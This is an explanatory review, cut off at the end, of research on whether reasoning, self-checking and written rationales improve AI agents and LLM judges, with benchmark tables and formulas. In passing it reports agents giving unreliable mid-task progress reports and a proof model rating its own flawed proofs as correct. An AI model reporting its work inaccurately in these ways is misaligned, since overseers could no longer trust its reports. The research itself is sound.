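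A scratchpad also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a system must work out a hidden rule. The system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) divides the work among several agents. Removing one agent's scratchpad lowered the score from 57.5% to 51.75% and the cost by 32%. The score was still far above the 30% from a single chain-of-thought prompt, so most of the system's advantage came from dividing up the work and checking solutions by running them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the scratchpad's benefit came from its content and how much from the extra tokens.

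In *Agent-Omit*, Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed one thought at a time from WebShop runs by Qwen3-8B. Removing a thought from the middle of a run tended to raise accuracy and save tokens, while removing one from the beginning or end did harm. The first thought usually contains the plan, and the model can often carry out the next few steps without restating it. But Qwen3-8B completed only about 7% of the WebShop tasks to begin with, so this evidence has the same weakness as the earlier WebShop results.

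Deleting all past thoughts was riskier. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three of five tests, including a drop from 17.8% to 10.3% on search questions, and raised it slightly on the other two. Ning and colleagues then trained the model to decide when to skip a thought or discard an old observation. Its WebShop score rose to 23.6% and its token use fell by almost half. This shows that an agent can skip some of its thoughts and still do well, but not that shorter reasoning is better, because the training also gave the model practice at the tasks.

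A written plan may make further thoughts unnecessary. *ReCAP* (2025) describes an agent that splits a task into subtasks and then splits those again. On a simulated cooking task that took about 40 rounds, leaving out the thoughts made little difference as long as the agent still wrote down its subtasks.

More thinking can also make an agent perform worse. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that forcing agents to think before every step did not consistently help them serve users. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 improved perception and planning in simulated physical environments but lowered success on tasks that needed precise movements, such as alignment and navigation.

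*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways in which thinking led an agent to a wrong answer that it avoided when it didn't think. In one case, it did a calculation in its reasoning instead of running code. In another, it searched for confirmation of an existing belief instead of searching for the answer. In the third, it decided that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to open it. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen, but in each one the agent reasoned instead of taking an action that would have given it better information.

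Thinking also does little to make an agent's progress reports more reliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares four current models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, with thinking on and off. The models followed the reporting rules 52 to 88 percentage points less often in the middle of a task than at the end, and turning thinking on changed their mid-task results by only −12.5 to +7.5 points. Someone supervising a long run should therefore check the agent's progress against what its tools have returned, even if the agent reasons before every step.

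## Asking a model to check its own answer

A user who asks a model to check an answer it has just given could have any of three procedures in mind:

- **Re-reading:** the model reviews its answer and then keeps or changes it.
- **Fresh questions:** the model answers new questions about the facts in its answer, ideally without seeing the answer.
- **An outside check:** the model compares its answer with a search result, the output of a program or some other source.

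When a model re-reads its answer, the draft and its reasoning are still in the context, so a mistake in them keeps influencing every token of the review. Asking the model fresh questions without showing it the draft can prevent this, but the model still relies on what it learned in training, and only an outside check adds information.

### Re-reading an answer

The best-known test of re-reading is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are now long out of date. The researchers told each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds of review.

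Other researchers had reported large gains from this procedure. But their software stopped the reviews as soon as an answer matched the correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this stopping rule.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
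| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The stopping rule could explain most of the gain on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the untried options each time it was told its answer was wrong, its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to about 82% after one guess and 88% after two, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

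Without the rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. Its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options are somewhat plausible and a request to look for problems pushes the model towards another option. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy. They tested every model except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions per dataset, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

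Huang and colleagues found two other ways a review can look better than it is. The first is to compare it with a single answer, even though a review takes several calls to the model. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated a problem over nine responses got 83.0% of GSM8K right, while a plain vote among nine answers got 88.2%. The second is to start from a poor prompt. In one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

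### When a second look pays

Whether re-reading helps depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each it starts with. If *b* is the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *b*)*R* − *bH*

Asking a model to review its answers raises accuracy only if *b* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), where *b* is the model's accuracy before the review, *R* is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and *H* is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, *R* must be more than nine times *H*.

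In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured these rates in 29 open models. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The unqualified "cannot" in the title of the 2023 paper therefore no longer holds, but for someone who hasn't tested the model, accepting its revisions is still almost as likely to lower accuracy as not.

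DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, gained 6.5 points on GSM8K by reviewing its own answers. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right ones to wrong. By the formula, reviews with those rates would lower accuracy if the model got more than 92% right before review.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, although the review changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. This gain needs more caution because the model solves most GSM8K problems when it writes out its steps, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that it had answered with little or no working. The second pass may have helped simply by letting it write out the calculation. The low first score would then be a weak baseline, like the one the poor first prompt produced in the writing task.

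A review can also leave accuracy unchanged because it never rejects anything. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right both before and after reviewing its answers. It gave an explicit verdict to keep 869 answers, at least 336 of which were wrong, since only 533 answers were right in total. It gave no clear verdict on another 432, and the software kept those by default.

The wording of the instruction mostly affects how much accuracy falls. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same first answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while pressing the models to switch made them change more additional right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

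### Asking fresh questions without the draft

Chain-of-Verification avoids some of these problems by splitting the answer into facts that the model can check separately. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, illustrated here with a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
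2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected list, without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The method's main advantage comes from hiding the draft during the third step, because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context. If the draft is in the context and says that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to give New York as her birthplace again. Without the draft, the model answers the question as if a new user had asked it.

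Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways to do that step. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one pass, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, it answers all the questions together without seeing the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. On 56 requests for lists of people like the one above, 17% of the names in the drafts were right, compared with 29% after the joint version, 36% after two-step and 32% after factored.

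The gain is possible because Llama 65B, the model tested, answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its draft lists were right. Open questions worked slightly better than yes-or-no ones, perhaps because the model tends to answer yes when the question states a fact.

The corrections also removed some right answers. With the two-step version, the average list went from 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones to 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong. If the model only deleted names, it kept 23% of the wrong ones and deleted 36% of the right ones. This helps when most of the draft is wrong, but at the same error rates, checking a mostly correct draft could remove more right names than wrong ones.

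Short biographies became more accurate. In the most elaborate version, the model also compared each new answer with the draft in a separate prompt. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Each biography therefore had about 9 correct facts both before and after, but about half as many wrong ones after.

These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues. A model can answer a question about a birthplace without seeing its draft, but a step in a calculation often makes sense only with the steps before it, so hiding the draft may mean solving the whole problem again. Fresh questions also can't help when the model has learned a fact wrongly or not at all. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may then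 confirm a wrong answer in specialised fields such as engineering, so it combines the method with retrieved documents.

A search result or a program's output can contradict an answer that the model would confirm on its own. For example, PaLM confirmed an incorrect date for *Reign Over Me* from memory but rejected it after reading the film's Wikipedia page. The source can also be wrong, and the model still has to detect the conflict and act on it.

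### Recovering from an error in the reasoning

The models in these 2023 experiments reviewed their work only when asked. Current reasoning models do so as they go, and they are much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results on five tasks where a model has to find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64% and 92%. Two versions of one Qwen3 model give a closer comparison. On word sorting, the reasoning version scored 51% and the ordinary version 3%, but both scored about 76% on arithmetic.

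Von Recum and colleagues tested whether nine open reasoning models recover when their reasoning goes wrong. They collected problems that all nine had solved: 600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text there. Some changes were misleading, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain of thought on another topic. Others were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or harmless, such as a paraphrase. The same model then continued from the altered text eight times, and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

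Most of the models passed nearly every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row, with reasoning between them.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) seems to show the opposite, at least for small models. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first few steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In one version, a calculation in those steps was wrong. The table shows how many of 100 problems each of seven models then solved.

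| Model | First steps correct | One calculation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, the supplied steps gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a similar case, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the wrong number a typo and recalculated it.

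The arithmetic errors cost the 13 models 18 points on average. Four other kinds of disturbance did less harm:

- Switching units partway through cost 8.6 points, though some questions didn't say which unit the answer should be in, so a few "wrong" answers may have been acceptable.
- Adding a false equation and attributing it to the problem's author cost 2.8 points.
- Leaving out steps cost 2.2 points.
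- Adding irrelevant remarks cost 0.4 points.

The false equations sometimes led to wrong answers even when the model did not use them. Given the statement that the author "thinks 40+5=4", Ministral 8B did not use the equation but reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

Several differences between the experiments help explain the contrasting results. The small models in the table are ordinary chat models, whereas von Recum and colleagues tested only models trained to reason at length. That training probably matters a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama 3.1 8B model on R1's reasoning, passed 94% of the time when its chain of thought was altered 30% of the way through. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model in the table solved only 61 of 100 problems after an arithmetic error.

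The position of the error matters too. Aravindan and Kejriwal put it in a short solution that the prompt presented as something to complete, so continuing from the error was a reasonable way to read the request. For the reasoning models, the error appeared inside a long chain of their own reasoning, often after correct work and with room to start again. They were also tested only on problems they had already solved, and needed five right answers out of eight rather than one out of one. Their near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they correct mistakes they make because a problem is too hard for them. The most capable models lost little in either experiment.

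### Checks that change nothing

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". These phrases may not reflect an actual check, and they don't show how often checking corrects an error.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) similarly found that about 85% to 95% of checks on intermediate results confirmed them. Skipping checks in situations where similar checks had rarely found errors saved up to 20.3% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

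A model that confirms most of its intermediate results may still be checking them. When nearly all the results are right, even a perfect checker confirms most of them, and only the few wrong ones distinguish it from a model that just appears to check. Both studies show that most checks in ordinary reasoning are unnecessary in hindsight, but this doesn't mean that the model isn't checking.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tries to rule out real checking by tracking the probability of the model's answer from step to step. In 1,704 late steps from 314 reasoning traces, the answer never changed, and in 90.1% of those steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. But the method had already flagged these steps as probably empty, so some of that stability is expected, and a real check of a right answer would often leave the probability flat too.

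A better test is to introduce an error and see whether the check affects the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the earlier steps but left a later, correct self-check alone, then made the model answer immediately. Sometimes the model used the self-check and answered correctly. In other cases it based its answer on the altered numbers, even though the correct result was in the text.

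They used this idea to score each step by how much altering its numbers changes the probability of the model's original answer. The score is an average over two conditions, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them altered too. On the MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, changed the probability by no more than half a percentage point. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was almost 60%.

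Those shares cover all kinds of steps, and most of the low-scoring ones were calculations, so they don't measure how often self-checks are empty. A low score can also mean that the same result appears elsewhere in the reasoning. The ignored self-checks are more informative. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations as it processed such a check, it reached the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. In those cases, the model had written a correct check and was able to use it, but didn't by default.

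Models do express doubt more often when their reasoning contains a problem. In the experiment with altered reasoning, about 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or a misleading step, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing all the reasoning up to the point of the change cut the share to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. However, the other changes affected only one step, so the loss of doubt may not fully explain the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing.

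Adding the word "Wait" straight after the altered text on the logic problems raised the pass rate by 7 to 21 points when the text had wandered onto another topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step. The word can prompt a model to look back, but whether it finds the mistake depends on the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 67% of the time when it took over chains begun by the much stronger QwQ-32B, while QwQ-32B passed 97% of the time when it took over the small model's chains.

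### Training a model to check itself

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach it to judge its solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three small Qwen2.5 models learned to do only the judging:

1. The model answers each maths problem eight times.
2. A program compares the answers with the reference and labels them right or wrong.
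3. The software discards malformed answers and problems the model never solved, then picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers from many different problems.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its own answers and says whether the answer is right. A correct verdict earns a reward, and solving the problem earns nothing.

Without equal numbers, a model that approves everything would earn a high reward whenever most of its answers were right. Chen and colleagues compared the result with ordinary training, which rewards right answers. The table gives average accuracy and length on six sets of maths problems, followed by the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

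| Model | Training | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | To solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | To check | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | To solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | To check | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To check | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

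Models trained only on checking solved about as many problems as those trained on solving, and used much shorter reasoning. They were also better at continuing from reasoning that contained inserted mistakes. With training that alternated between the two, the smallest and largest models solved even more problems (22.7% and 40.3%). For the mid-sized model, alternating made almost no difference compared with checking alone (29.4% against 29.5%).

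The advantage in judging shrank with model size, from 16 points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest, so it may not carry over to bigger models. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of training to check, because ordinary training to solve problems did little for the smallest model. That model, using a vote among its answers, got 52.2% of the MATH500 problems right before either kind of training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. Using the verdicts of the version trained to check in its own vote raised the score to 56.4%.

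Self-approval is also a problem in more advanced work. When DeepSeek asked its proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to rate the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier had found faults. It could repair those faults once the verifier identified them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a reward that addresses this, in which the verifier scores both the proof and the model's assessment of it. A false claim of correctness lowers the model's reward, so the model does best by finding and fixing as many problems as it can before it finishes.

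## Having a second model reason before it gives a verdict

Developers who use a second model as a judge, as DeepSeek did for its proofs, have to decide what, if anything, it writes before its verdict. The judge can output a score with no text, answer yes or no, or explain what it checked (a rationale) and then give the verdict. In most experiments on this choice, the judge sees the whole response, including any steps, and only what the judge writes changes.

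### From a bare score to a written rationale

Developers have usually trained judges for maths problems as classifiers, called discriminative verifiers. They show a language model correct and incorrect solutions and train it to output a single number, its estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. The model writes no reasoning, so it has only one pass through its layers to find a mistake.

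Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to give the verdict as text instead. Given a question *q* and a solution *s*, the simplest version answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of the token "Yes":

score(*q*, *s*) = P(Yes | *q*, *s*)

Using the probability instead of the word keeps some information about how close the decision was, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would both come out as "Yes".

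A second version writes a rationale *v* first:

score(*q*, *s*) = P(Yes | *q*, *s*, *v*), with *v* drawn from P(*v* | *q*, *s*)

A single rationale can contain a mistake of its own, so the judge samples *K* of them, usually 32, and averages the results:

score(*q*, *s*) = (1/*K*) Σ P(Yes | *q*, *s*, *vₖ*)

This is self-consistency applied to a verdict.

In one problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution used $8 as the price of the pair instead of $16, as if $10 covered both services, so its answer was that Tim saves $42. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the judge with rationales recalculated the price of the pair and scored it 0.0015. The gap was smaller for a solution with an algebra slip, which averaged 0.438 with rationales and scored 0.827 from the discriminative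 verifier.

### How much of the gain comes from the rationale

Zhang and colleagues mainly measured best-of-N accuracy. The generator writes *N* solutions to a problem, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer.

| Test | One solution | Best-of-N, judge with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks (sorting words, joining last letters) | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 73% | 93.4% |
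| MATH | 28% | 44.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 53.5% |

These gains combine the effects of choosing among several solutions, training the judge, having it write rationales, and averaging over 32 rationales. Results on four sets of maths questions from MMLU help to separate these effects because they include a trained judge that writes no rationale.

| Questions | One solution | Chosen by discriminative verifier | Chosen by judge with rationales |
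|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the judge achieved 12.1 of the 15.6 points without reasoning before its verdict, and the rationales and averaging added the other 3.5. In elementary maths they added half a point. They made much more difference on the algorithmic tasks, where the judge performed almost as well as a perfect one.

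Other comparisons narrow this down further:

- **The yes-or-no format:** the version that answers directly did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so turning the score into a word explains little of the gain.
- **Averaging:** on GSM8K, two sampled rationales were enough to beat the single most likely one. On college maths, one rationale was already enough to beat the discriminative verifier.
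- **Training:** Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model with no training as a judge, did worse than the small trained judges even though it also wrote 32 rationales and took a vote.

The quality of the training rationales mattered too. For the algorithmic tasks, a program generated correct rationales. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro was shown a correct solution and wrote the rationales, and Zhang and colleagues kept those that reached the right verdict. When the model isn't shown a correct solution, many poor rationales pass that filter, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Judges trained on rationales written this way did significantly worse.

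### Small judges with reasoning switched on

Most people who use a model as a judge don't train it for the job. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's general ability to reason helps it judge without that training. They used three small Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two responses. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Random guessing would score 50%.

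| Category | 0.6B, off → on | 1.7B, off → on | 4B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

For the 4B model, reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much. The smallest model stayed below 50% on two categories even with reasoning.

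Reasoning also made the 4B judge less sensitive to the order and length of the responses. When the two responses swapped places, its verdict stayed the same in 91.3% of cases with reasoning and 83.4% without. When another model had padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without.

Safety was the exception. A rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply, raised the 4B model's accuracy without reasoning from 84.2% to 95.3%, and the 1.7B model's from 71.6% to 84.5%. The rubrics defined a proper refusal and penalised needless refusals. A judge that hasn't been given such a policy can't work it out by reasoning longer. The 0.6B model did slightly worse with the rubric, so a judge also needs to be capable enough to apply one.

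### How a rationale can discard information

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people had rated. The models scored each response from 1 to 9, with or without writing a brief explanation first.

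A model acting as a judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and software normally keeps only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues compared this with taking the mean of all the scores, weighted by probability. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean, judges that wrote no explanation did better than judges that wrote one.

An invented example shows why. Suppose response A is slightly better than response B, and a judge that writes no explanation assigns these probabilities on a five-point scale:

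| Response | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |

The most likely scores are tied, but A correctly has the higher mean. Suppose the judge writes an explanation first, and each explanation leads to one score. Praise for a response might lead to a 5, and attention to a flaw might lead to a 3. If these scores occur with the probabilities in the table, one explanation per response puts A ahead 45% of the time, gives a tie 42% of the time and puts B ahead 13% of the time. Taking the mean no longer helps, because after the explanation nearly all the probability is on one score.

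When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its score fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one.

The effect of explaining on accuracy depended on whether Wang and colleagues used the model's mean score or its most likely score. Leaving out the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score. For GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0% with the mean and lowered it from 85.1% to 84.0% with the most likely score. Someone who can see only the text of GPT-4o's verdict would therefore find that explanations slightly improve its accuracy.

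Leaving out the explanation made the smaller models less accurate when they had to pick the better of two responses without scoring them. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. On MT-Bench, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, far below chance.

### Keeping the reasoning and the spread

Sampling many rationales, as in *Generative Verifiers*, can avoid this problem. Each rationale may lead to a single score, but the scores vary between rationales, and their average reflects that spread. In the example above, the average over many rationales would again be 4.2 for A and 3.8 for B.

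Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined both kinds of averaging. Their judge analyses two attempts at a task and then scores each of them. For each attempt, the final score is

*R* = (1/*CK*) Σ Σ Σ *p*(*g*) · *g*

where *p*(*g*) is the probability of giving score *g*. The sums run over all possible scores, *K* repeated analyses and *C* separate criteria, such as whether the attempt meets every requirement and whether the logs contain errors.

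Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. When attempts were compared by their most likely score, 26.7% of the pairs were tied after one analysis. Comparing them by their mean score produced no ties, and accuracy was 74.7% after one analysis and 77.5% after 16. In one pair, both agents tried to speed up a database query, but only one properly checked that the new query returned the same results. Kwok and colleagues had the model judge this pair 100 times.

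| Method | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Mean, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Mean, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a tie counts as half a success, the totals are 56, 69 and 77. But the judge that produced all the ties never preferred the wrong attempt. That judge might suit someone who can pass ties to a person, but anyone who needs an automatic choice would do better with the mean.

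In best-of-N tests, this judge raised GPT-5.5's success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so this was about 38% of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, about 25% of the possible improvement to 84.4%. The comparison of scoring methods shows that the mean is still useful after a written analysis, but it doesn't show whether the analysis itself helped.

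The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which many commercial models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for those models.

### Consistent verdicts with and without an explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges' verdicts are consistent, which can be done without knowing the right verdicts. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models judge every pair of answers in both orders. In the hard version of the test, all six answers came from the same model, so the differences between them were small. The table shows how often six of the judges changed their verdict on these pairs when the order was reversed.

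| Judge | Explanation first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |

On the easy pairs, leaving out the explanation made ten of the 13 judges less consistent. On the hard pairs, it made seven less consistent and six more consistent, though some of the changes were tiny. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation while the strongest can do without it. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges and improved without an explanation, while the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Also, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a verdict doesn't necessarily remove its reasoning, because it can reason before it writes anything the user sees.

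A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the longer answer, or called every pair a tie, would never contradict itself. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, but that doesn't show that changing one judge's consistency would change its accuracy by a similar amount.

A fixed rubric also reduced the rate of contradictory verdicts by 16.1%. The judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair. A judge that writes a new explanation for each pair can apply different standards to the same question.

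### What explains the disagreement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, testing Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with reasoning on and off. Because they compared each model with itself, differences between models can't explain the results. Relative to the extra computation, the gains were largest in maths and code. Gains were small on safety and knowledge questions, and accuracy sometimes fell.

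The individual cases suggest why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check steps or reconcile several requirements, but made little difference when the better response was obvious. It made verdicts worse when the judge went beyond the question and based its verdict on irrelevant considerations.

This pattern fits most of the results from Jayarao and colleagues, whose two larger judges gained about 20 points on maths and code and at most 3.5 on safety. These judges also made large gains on Chat Hard, where the pairs are ordinary conversations but telling them apart takes a close comparison, so the gain doesn't depend only on the subject.

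The type of reasoning probably matters too. When GPT-4o chose directly between two responses on the maths and code pairs in RewardBench, it scored 93.0% with a brief explanation and 93.6% without one. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, rose from 77.1% to 96.1% when it used the long reasoning its developers had trained it to do. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different prompts and ways of reading the verdict. Still, the evidence against brief explanations from ordinary chat models shouldn't count fully against reasoning models.

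Model size remains the main uncertainty. The comparisons of judging with and without reasoning used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones were already better judges without reasoning. A much stronger judge may therefore gain less from reasoning than these models did.

### Choosing which verdicts need reasoning

If reasoning helps with only some verdicts, a router can decide when to use it. A router is a small program that reads the question and the two responses and switches the judge's reasoning on or off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes one that solves

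maximise E[correct verdicts], subject to E[cost] ≤ *C*

where a verdict without reasoning costs 1 and *C* is the budget. On three datasets, a verdict with reasoning used on average 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens as one without.

A router trained on one kind of question may do badly on another, or use too much compute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore optimise for the worst case among all mixtures of the training examples that are close enough to the original mixture. Training gives extra weight to examples where the router's choices led to wrong verdicts or heavy compute use.

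On data similar to its training data, the router was as accurate as constant reasoning, and often more accurate, at about half the cost. With a budget of 4, its accuracy on the three benchmarks was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for the three sizes of judge. It beat the best competing router by about one point for two of the sizes and by 0.6 points for the third. One competitor was less accurate but used about 2.6 of the budget rather than 3.4 to 3.9.

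Most of the benefit of reasoning selectively is saved computation. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, on 22.5% of the Chat Hard pairs the 4B judge was right only when it reasoned, and on 4.0% it was right only when it didn't. A router that always chose the better mode would therefore beat constant reasoning by just four percentage points. On ordinary chat, both modes were right on 93.4% of pairs, so reasoning mostly wasted computation.

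### Judges that solve the problem again

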